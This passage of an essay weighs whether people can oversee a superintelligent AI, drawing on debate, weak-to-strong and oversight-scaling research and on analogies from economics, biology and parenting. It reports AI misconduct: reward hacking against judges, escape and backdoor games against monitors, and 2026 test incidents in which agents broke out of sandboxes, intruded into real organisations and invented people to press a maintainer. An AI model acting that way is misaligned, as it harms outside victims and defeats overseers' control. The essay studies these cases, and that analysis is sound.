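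A large police force also gives less protection if its members all run the same software and so miss the same offences. Turney's wolves give even less, because each has a reason to ignore offences.

Shepherds protect sheep with dogs, which are descended from wolves. They can trust the dogs partly because people spent thousands of years breeding them, and partly because a shepherd can count his sheep in the evening. Machine supervisors would be easier to trust if people could check their work as simply.

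### When checking takes less skill than doing

Checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof spells out every step precisely enough for a program to check it against a fixed list of rules. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier announced that a program called Coq had checked a complete proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. The part of Coq that checks proofs could verify this one even though it could not have found it.

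Proofs are easier to check than programs because the author of a proof must supply every step. The halting problem shows that no program can check every other program, but the same proof checker that works on a human's proof would still reject a much longer one from a superintelligence at the first false step. People would only have to make sure that the theorem was the one they wanted proved.

A long plan with delayed effects is hard to check. Suppose an AI proposes to restore a country's fisheries over 30 years in 50 steps. No list of rules defines a good step, and steps that are harmless alone may do damage together. Fifty steps form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. To judge the plan, an overseer would have to forecast fish stocks, fleets and markets about as well as the planner did. She could wait for the results instead, but a mistake might not show until year 20, after the damage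 was done.

Software often falls between these cases. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could test the code, but only in situations that somebody had thought of.

Most plans for overseeing stronger systems assume that it is easier to recognise or criticise a correct answer than to produce one, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A second AI acting as a critic could make this true of more tasks. If it finds the one dangerous pair among the 1,225 in the fisheries plan, the overseer has only that pair to examine, though she still has to tell a real danger from an invented one.

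### What Ashby's law requires

People who think control is impossible often cite the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956 and which is summarized as "only variety can destroy variety." This seems to mean that a simple controller cannot control a complex system, and therefore that people cannot control a superintelligence.

The law follows from counting. Suppose six kinds of gust can hit a boat, and the helmsman can put the rudder in three positions. In any one position, each kind of gust pushes the boat onto a different heading. He can then bring the boat onto a given heading after at most three kinds of gust, one for each rudder position, so the six kinds will leave him with at least two headings, however clever he is. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* different outcomes. To hold one heading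 against all six kinds of gust, he needs at least six rudder positions.

"Variety" here means the number of different disturbances and the number of different responses. It doesn't measure the intelligence of whatever causes the disturbances. A thermostat can keep a lecture hall full of physicists at 20 degrees because it has to counter only heat and cold.

The result also assumes that any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. An off switch breaks this condition because one response can counter thousands of disturbances. Cutting a machine's power stops it whether it is about to poison a reservoir or empty a bank account.

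Greater intelligence makes control harder when it adds disturbances that existing responses do not cover. A cleverer machine may find more ways to do harm, including some that an off switch cannot stop, such as copying itself to another computer. People also want useful work from the machine, so they cannot leave it off and must notice when it is about to do harm. Ashby's law does not imply that only an equal intelligence can overcome these difficulties.

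### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Nobody can yet test how well people oversee a superintelligence, so researchers use weaker AI models in place of people. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model could teach a much stronger one. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, where it made some mistakes. They then trained a large model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do.

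The experiments measured how much of the performance gap between the two models the large one recovered when trained on the small one's labels. For example, if the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Adjusting the training to encourage GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. In chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when it was small, but almost none of it when their teachers were the weakest. When the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. That task is the closest of the three to how developers train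 models to behave well.

These results may overstate how well human teachers would do. In another test, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's answer to each question, so the student could easily copy it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the adjusted training from about 80% to 5%. A superintelligence would probably be good at predicting what people will say, so it could learn to repeat their mistakes even when it could answer correctly.

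The strong model in Burns and colleagues' experiments was not trying to deceive anyone. In their wider plan, they assume that a model that has just finished its initial training on text will have no long-term goals to hide. They could also measure success only because they had the correct answers, which people will not have for problems that only a superintelligence can solve.

Later research examines the method's limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes them mainly to the weak teacher and to what the training rewards, and warns that too much training makes the student copy its teacher's errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) introduces a measure of cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak one is unsure. These cases are especially dangerous because an overseer may defer to the strong model's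 confidence. The measure's name includes the word "deception", but a model can be confidently wrong without intending to mislead.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers before a human judge. They expected that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side would have an advantage.

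Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about science fiction stories. Two AI debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could quote the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine. With debate, AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without debate, the figures were 48% and 60%.

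One debater was therefore trying to mislead the judge, but only because it was instructed to, and its opponent was always defending the truth. The debaters also had more information than the judges but were about as capable, and any judge could have answered the questions after reading the story. An overseer might be unable to follow a superintelligence's argument even with access to every document.

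Khan and colleagues also tested judges who heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for a wrong answer half the time. These judges became less accurate as the advisers became more persuasive, whereas judges of debates became more accurate when the speakers were more persuasive. A skilled speaker seems much safer when another speaker has a reason to expose its errors.

But people may be poor at spotting errors on their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when AI models argued for them than when humans did. It suggests that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

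Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which debate under this condition did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The usual comparison with a single adviser is tilted in debate's favour. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges do worse with one adviser than with debate in experiments that assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Debate would have a harder time beating an adviser that usually tries to be right.

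In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both problems by showing the judge the whole task and not making any model defend an answer it considered wrong. They didn't tell any model to deceive. A strong model solved a programming or logic task, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the answer.

The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its claims instead of merely summarising them. For example, the judge can test a claim that a program fails on a particular input by working through that input. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge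 that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

A judge much weaker than the two advisers in a debate may be unable to test their claims. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges did about 6 points better when the advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3 points worse. The method is promising for weak judges but risky if both advisers want to mislead, because they could agree on a false answer.

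Carro and colleagues studied people judging questions outside their expertise, such as whether "mirror life", built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, raises safety concerns. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three short rounds, with one assigned the false claim. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser made no significant difference.

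That is an improvement, but these judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and guessing would have been wrong half the time. Combining several people's judgements, and weighting confident ones more heavily, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

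Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss the debates in groups of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In groups of different models with varied personas, minority judges gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Anyone setting up Molloy's AI police would therefore do better to use different kinds of AI.

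### When training rewards convincing the judge

In most of these experiments, the stronger models did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Developers do train models on the verdicts of human or AI judges, so a model can learn a judge's weaknesses. To study this, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics and rewarded it whenever a smaller Gemini model judged its answer correct (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026).

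The model started slightly below the judge's own level of about 66% and soon passed it. With further training, the judge approved more of its answers, but fewer of them were right. Nobody had told the model to deceive. Training rewarded it for convincing the judge, so wrong solutions that looked right received the same reward as correct ones. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same model and rewarded when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with an answer key in place of the judge. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without an answer key, developers would not know when to stop, so they need a method that does not get worse if they train for too long.

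The critic could exploit the judge too, because the judge favoured long answers. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of training with debate unless developers restrict the players.

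In a separate test, the researchers did prompt the model to behave in a misaligned way. Training still made its answers more accurate, and debate again worked better than the judge alone. This is encouraging, but training may remove an aim that comes from a prompt more easily than one the model has acquired for itself.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard" and a "Houdini". The stronger side, Houdini, tried to deceive or escape only because the researchers had instructed it to defeat oversight.

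They rated each model's general ability on a scale like the one used for chess players, based on which chatbots' answers people preferred. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points, at which people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | The Guard's task | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
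|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdinis improved much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improved, Houdinis did not | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tosses a coin succeeds 50% of the time. In the other three games, the estimates are far below 46%, the share of harmful proposals the human had to stop for her veto to be worth keeping, and they fall further as the gap widens. The estimates are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results rather than from matches between players that far apart. The games are also simple. The wargame is a role-play in which another model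 determines what happens, and talking about an escape is much easier than carrying one out. In the code game, stronger Houdinis did better because more of their hidden flaws worked, not because they hid them better.

The estimates already include the benefit of overseeing in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Small steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues find that more steps help when Guards have the advantage, and that a single step is best when Houdinis have it.

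They also consider a case in which people must repeat the process and any failure permanently ends their control. If each round has a 10% chance of failure, people have an even chance of losing control within seven rounds. If the chance is 1%, the odds of losing control become even after about 69 rounds.

The choice of game can matter more than the gap in intelligence between the players. Engels and colleagues tested their method on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21 cannot lose, so a child who knows this and goes first will beat a superintelligence. If overseers could turn more of their work into tasks with a perfect strategy that they can learn, the system's extra intelligence would not help it. Proof checking comes close to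 this, but nobody knows how to turn checking a 30-year plan into such a task.

How much an overseer reasons may matter as well as its ability. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five AI supervisors that could step in when an AI agent was about to fail at its task. The two best, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also reasoned the most at each check. But the failing agents were the weaker ones in the test, so the study does not show that a weak supervisor can catch a strong agent's mistakes.

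Overseers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but reports in 2026 found that monitoring it has become less reliable in leading models. Debate and similar methods have not yet replaced this monitoring in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, and no research on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

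## Existing cases of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent

Intelligent people take orders from less intelligent ones every day, though nobody has yet had to oversee a superintelligence. Writers on AI have also found such cases in families, in genetics and inside the brain. A case is a useful precedent for AI only if whatever keeps the more intelligent party under control would still work across a much larger gap in ability.

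### Employers and clever staff

In September 2000, Molloy wrote to the Extropians list that smart but poor people go to work for rich, dumb ones "all the time". He recalled that Henry Ford, or perhaps Edison, had credited his success to hiring people smarter than himself. Leitl replied, "Do you work for rabbits? For daisies?" and asked what people could give a superhuman AI that it could not get for itself.

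An engineer follows a less intelligent boss's instructions because she needs a salary and he has the money. If she inherits a fortune, she can quit. People look after rabbits without being controlled by them. A vet who treats a rabbit works for its owner, and will neuter the rabbit whatever it wants. An AI that relied on people for electricity and computer chips would be in the engineer's position at first, but it might learn to supply itself. Comparative advantage could then give it a reason to keep trading with people, but not to obey them.

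Molloy also said that his robot would be his because he had bought it. Leitl replied that something much smarter than its owner would own him instead. He added that a robot able to protect its owner from superhuman attackers could not act predictably, because the attackers would exploit any pattern. Nobody, he concluded, could then distinguish the robot from the enemy. That conclusion goes too far, since a chess champion's moves are hard to predict although everyone knows she is trying to win. But the owner could not work out the robot's aim by following its moves, so he would need some other way to know it.

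Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, later made Molloy's comparison to a much larger audience. Harrison Dupré quotes him in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* as saying that most people "have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves". According to Entrepreneur, he told an Nvidia conference in 2025 that people would still be the boss of AI systems smarter than them.

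LeCun thinks that fears about AI confuse intelligence with dominance. According to The Decoder, he points out that the smartest person in a company does not automatically run it. He traces hierarchies to an urge to dominate, which varies from person to person and which he says evolved in social species. Orangutans, he says, are smart but not social, and do not have this urge.

The most intelligent people rarely rule. One reason is that a brilliant physicist is one person among millions, who together know far more than she does and can use the police to restrain her. An AI that could run as a million copies would not be outnumbered in this way. An AI could also seek control without any urge to dominate, because control is useful for other goals. Similarly, in Omohundro's example, a chess robot has a reason to stay switched on because it can't win games when it is off.

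### Hanson's argument from economics

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had warned that AI systems might pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, until people lost their influence over the future. Hanson treats this as a principal-agent problem. An agent can earn *agency rents*, extra gains it makes because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work.

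Suppose a steward makes an estate yield 100 a year and keeps 10. A cleverer steward makes it yield 200 and keeps 20, so the owner's income rises from 90 to 180. The owner would be worse off only if the cleverer steward kept more than 110, or 55% of the yield instead of 10%. Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supports such a jump in the steward's share. Economists' models typically produce modest rents even though they usually assume that agents are perfectly rational.

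Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom, and suspected that the child would be better off with more capable agents. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in April 1483. By the end of June his uncle and protector, Richard, had taken the throne, and Edward disappeared that summer.

One case proves little, because advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too. Evidence against Hanson would need to show that child rulers lose their thrones to advisers more often than adults do. But Edward's fate does show a limit of most of the economic models, which assume that courts will enforce any contract. No court could have enforced one against Richard once he controlled the kingdom's soldiers.

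We can also learn little from the models about gaps in intelligence. Most assume that both principal and agent are perfectly rational and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. If the agent can only work or shirk, extra intelligence doesn't help it, because there is no third option to discover. Hanson said that some models did have less rational principals, and that agents in those models did not gain huge extra rents. A reader asked for examples and found that the papers Hanson suggested dealt with less rational agents, or with principals and agents who were equally limited. Other critics searched the literature, consulted specialists and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson may still be right, but two papers are little evidence for a general conclusion.

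He claims that smarter agents cause no more trouble "all else equal", but he also says that agency problems are worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, are harder to replace, or can coordinate more easily. A superintelligence could probably hide more and would probably be harder to replace. Its copies might coordinate very well, although they might also compete and so reduce one another's rents. The agents' goals also matter. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervising AI that assigns tasks to other AIs. In that setting, hidden information does no harm if the agents' incentives fully match the supervisor's, but it can cause losses if they differ.

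Modest rents can also add up. If AI agents keep 2% of people's wealth every year and invest it at the same rate as people do, they will own half of all wealth within 35 years. If wealth grows by 3% a year, people will still get richer throughout and may see no reason to object. Christiano has said that a gradual loss of influence like this is closer to his concern than a sudden jump in rents.

### The mother and the baby

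The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton does not expect people to stay in control of AI. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* reports that he compared people to three-year-olds in a playground who employ the adult in charge but could not control that adult for long. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He therefore wants developers to give AI maternal instincts.

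A baby cannot overpower, outwit or pay its mother. According to ABC 17 News, Hinton said that mothers have both instincts and social pressure to care for their babies. The social pressure comes from other adults who are about as intelligent as the mother, so for a superintelligence it might have to come from other AIs. The instinct does not depend on the gap in intelligence being small, since a brilliant mother is no less attached to her baby, and her intelligence helps her look after it.

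But a baby has very little control over its mother, if control means being able to stop or redirect her. Its crying can make her come, but won't stop her from having it vaccinated. Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), a critical article in Chinese, reports the objection that caring for someone doesn't mean obeying them. A mother who thinks motorcycles are dangerous may forbid her child to ride one. The article also says that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected the proposal as a surrender of human dignity. People also might never become independent of an AI mother the way children become independent of their parents.

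Another objection in the article comes from evolution. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours helping a relative when *r* × *B* is greater than *C*. *B* is how much the relative gains in reproduction, *C* is how much the helper loses, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a mother and child, *r* is 0.5, so the child must gain more than twice what the mother loses. An AI shares no genes with people, so *r* is 0 and selection never favours helping them.

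Hamilton's rule explains how parental care could evolve, but AI developers do not have to rely on evolution to produce it. Adoptive parents love children who are not related to them. The reed warbler is a better reason for caution. It will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because it responds to an open beak and begging calls regardless of which chick they come from. An AI trained to respond to signs of human happiness might similarly produce those signs without making people happy.

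Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that a maternal instinct exists. She notes that many women do not bond with their babies at once and that attachment often develops through learning. If so, "instinct" is the wrong word, but Hinton's proposal may still work, since developers train AI systems anyway. Variation among mothers is a bigger problem, because some neglect or harm their children. Humanity survives this because each mother has only a few children, but a superintelligence might have everyone in its care. Hinton himself said only that "most" AI mothers would want to keep the instinct.

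LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder, he wants to build AI systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within guardrails that include subservience to humans, empathy and simple rules such as not running people over. He compares these guardrails to animal instincts. His confidence that people will remain the boss therefore rests on how developers build AI systems, not on whatever makes human employees obey. His two main guardrails, subservience and empathy, can also conflict, as in altamira's example of an order that would harm the person giving it.

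Hinton has continued to support the proposal, without claiming to know how to carry it out. In Toronto in 2026 he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He added that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, so his plan also requires the caring AIs to be strong enough to defeat the rogue ones. That October he said humanity would be "toast" without AI that cares about people. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that AI cares about people.

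At a festival in Tenerife the same month, Hinton explained why an AI that could rewrite its own code might leave the instinct alone. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he compared the AI to a mother who would like to sleep while her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her because she knows the baby would suffer. He also warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. An AI that notices it is being tested may behave well to pass, which would make it hard to check whether it had the instinct.

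According to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he has since called it foolish to keep building such systems before people know how to live alongside them, and he wants companies to prove to an independent authority that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He evidently does not think the idea of an AI mother makes it safe to go ahead.

### Genes and the long leash

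Two decades before the Extropians discussed the image of a leash, the physicist Charles Lumsden and the biologist Edward O. Wilson used it for a different kind of control. They wrote in *Genes, Mind, and Culture* (1981) that genes keep culture on a leash. People can invent all sorts of customs, but inherited tendencies, such as an aversion to incest, make some customs far more likely to last than others.

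Genes have no intelligence and cannot respond to events as they happen. In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared them to engineers controlling a distant spacecraft. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a craft there has to make many decisions by itself. The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the comparison in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), describing genetic control as a leash. A reflex is a short leash because it fixes the response in advance. Humans are largely on a long leash, with general desires and a brain that works out how to satisfy them.

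Contraception shows how such a leash can fail. Natural selection favoured a desire for sex because sex usually led to children. Once people could satisfy that desire without having children, they had fewer of them, and they didn't have to remove or fight the desire to do so. The world average has fallen from about five children per woman in the 1960s to just over two.

The leash held for most of human history, and there are now more than eight billion people. It failed when intelligence produced options that had not existed while the desire was evolving. A superintelligence would probably produce many more such options, and much faster. Evolution can also correct its failures, since people who strongly want children will tend to leave more descendants, but the makers of a superintelligence might not get another attempt.

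### Simple circuits and a clever cortex

The brain offers a more encouraging example. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a large part, including the cortex, that learns during life, and a much smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are mostly innate. The smaller part doesn't represent concepts such as money or marriage. It produces signals such as hunger, pain and pleasure, and the larger part learns to make plans that lead to better signals.

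Byrnes discusses an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013. Rats learned that whenever a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth, so they avoided the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats hurried towards it, although they had never enjoyed the taste of salt. On Byrnes's account, the learning part of the brain predicted the taste of salt, and the innate part now responded to that prediction as something good, without needing any information about levers.

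People might therefore be able to steer a more intelligent system without understanding its plans, if it reliably translated them into a few results that people could judge. In the brain, experience soon corrects a false prediction. If someone expects food to taste salty, for example, they find out when they eat it. False predictions about a 30-year plan for a country's fisheries could not be corrected as quickly. According to Byrnes, researchers have not yet worked out which signals would make a powerful AI learning system care about people.

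People also use the cortex to get around the simpler circuits. They use sweeteners to taste sugar without the calories, and millions now take drugs such as semaglutide to reduce their appetite. Far fewer would take a pill to stop loving their children. The mother in Hinton's example keeps her instinct because she values the child it protects, whereas a dieter sees hunger as a nuisance. An AI that could edit itself might keep its concern for people if it valued them as the mother values her child, but remove that concern if it merely got in the way of the AI's other goals.

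### Gorillas and ants

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell describes the opposite case, in which the more intelligent control the less intelligent. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as people allow it. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their power and independence alongside more intelligent machines.

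The gorillas' ancestors did not design humans or try to restrain them, so their case shows what can happen without a leash, but not whether a leash would fail. It also shows that a species can survive without controlling a more intelligent one. More than 1,000 mountain gorillas live in parks where rangers protect them, because some people care about them. Chickens are treated worse, and according to ABC Color, Hinton said that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and so do not consider chickens worthy of rights.

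In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer sets aside the question of willingness by supposing that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He then asks what instructions would produce a result the ants could call a success, and tries out seven arrangements in short fictional memoirs by the humans.

| What the humans do for the ants | What goes wrong |
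|---|---|
| Carry out tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and an epidemic destroys colonies |
| Act freely to get the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
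| Tell the ants what they learn, without intervening | They can report food and predators but cannot explain disease |
| Use their knowledge, but only in actions that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use a fungicide |
| Do anything except alter what is sacred to ants, such as the ant hill | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, who can never leave Earth |
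| Do what the ants would want if they understood everything | A council argues over whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light |

Most of these limits keep the ants in charge by confining the humans to what ants can understand, which gives up much of the help humans could provide. The last arrangement avoids this, but Conitzer doubts that its question has an answer, since ants that could understand space travel would no longer be like ants. If the council instead decided what was good for ants, its judgement would replace theirs.

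Unlike ants, people can ask for things in general terms. A patient can tell a surgeon that she wants to live and keep the use of her hands without understanding anaesthetics. People could similarly ask a superintelligence to cure diseases by methods they do not understand. Such requests would avoid several of the failures in the memoirs, but they would not specify what people want in situations they have never imagined.

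Conitzer suggests that many researchers who work on controlling AI have a smaller gap in intelligence in mind. An AI might understand each subject only as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still usefully take part in decisions. He sees little reason to expect AI to stop there, and thinks quantum physics may already be near the limit of what humans can grasp. He finds it more realistic that an AI with a few superhuman abilities, such as engineering a deadly organism, could be dangerous while still inferior to people in other ways. Methods that would fail with a superintelligence could still help with such an AI.

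### What could hold a superintelligence

Five mechanisms account for most of the control in these cases. Several usually work together, as when an employee needs her wages and also fears being sued.

| Mechanism | Where it works now | What happens as the gap grows | Could it hold an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Employees need wages | It ends when the agent can supply itself | Yes, while AI needs people to run power stations and make chips |
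| Law | Courts enforce contracts against clever managers | It fails if the offender becomes stronger than the enforcers | Only if people, or AIs they can trust, can still enforce it |
| Numbers | Millions of people outnumber any genius | It still works against a single mind with limited power | Doubtful, because software can be copied |
| A small gap | An employer can judge results or consult another expert | It disappears | Only before AI becomes superintelligent |
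| Built-in drives | Mothers care for babies, and hunger steers the cortex | They can last, but the agent finds new ways to satisfy or remove them | Yes, if developers can instil the right drives |

Built-in drives are the only mechanism here that does not necessarily weaken as the agent becomes more intelligent. They also give people the least say, because an AI that cares about people may still overrule them. A drive to accept correction would give people more say, but none of these cases has anything like it. Mothers do not let babies correct them, and the cortex works around hunger when it can.

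The other mechanisms could still help developers get the drives right. While an AI depends on people and they can judge its work, developers can retrain it if it turns out to care about the wrong things. But they have to find such faults in time, and Hinton's Volkswagen effect would hide the faults until the AI no longer needed anything from people.

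## Whether limits on AI systems have held in practice

In May 2000 Tymes described two ways a leash could fail. The AI could break it, or people could end up using AIs without one because they were slightly cheaper. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence on both, although none of the systems involved was a superintelligence.

### Three incidents in the summer of 2026

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems so they can decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In July 2026, during such a test, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging platform. By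 19 July they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board were among those 198. When they got stuck, they looked for answers on other companies' computers. Most of them already had the answer they needed but kept intruding for days, because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. The further intrusion did nothing for their scores. Tymes wrote that leashes can break if whoever breaks them benefits, but in this case the agents only had to believe, mistakenly, that they would benefit.

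After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had not noticed any of this before the review, and neither had the two organisations it was able to contact.

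The third disclosure came in August from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

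### What the incidents do not show

Only OpenAI's case resembles a broken leash, because its agents broke through a barrier that was in place to keep them off the internet. Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access on by mistake and told the models it was off. AISI had deliberately allowed access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do.

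Anthropic's three models behaved differently when nothing stopped them. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest model, which Anthropic used only for research, realised that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these three cases, which were not a controlled comparison.

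Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test. This is the reverse of Hinton's Volkswagen effect, in which an AI behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested. An AI that makes Mythos 5's mistake may do harm it would otherwise have refused to do, even if it has no bad aims. Telling models that nothing around them is real therefore makes any gap in their confinement more dangerous.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The image fits these cases better than a dog straining at its leash, because a genie does what someone asked, but in a way nobody wanted. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete their assigned task. The incidents therefore support Wiener's worry about machines given badly stated purposes more than the fear of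 a machine that wants to be free.

OpenAI's agents also ran without the safeguards the company puts on its public products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual set-up, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both figures come from the company, which had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so they may not apply to a new kind of failure.

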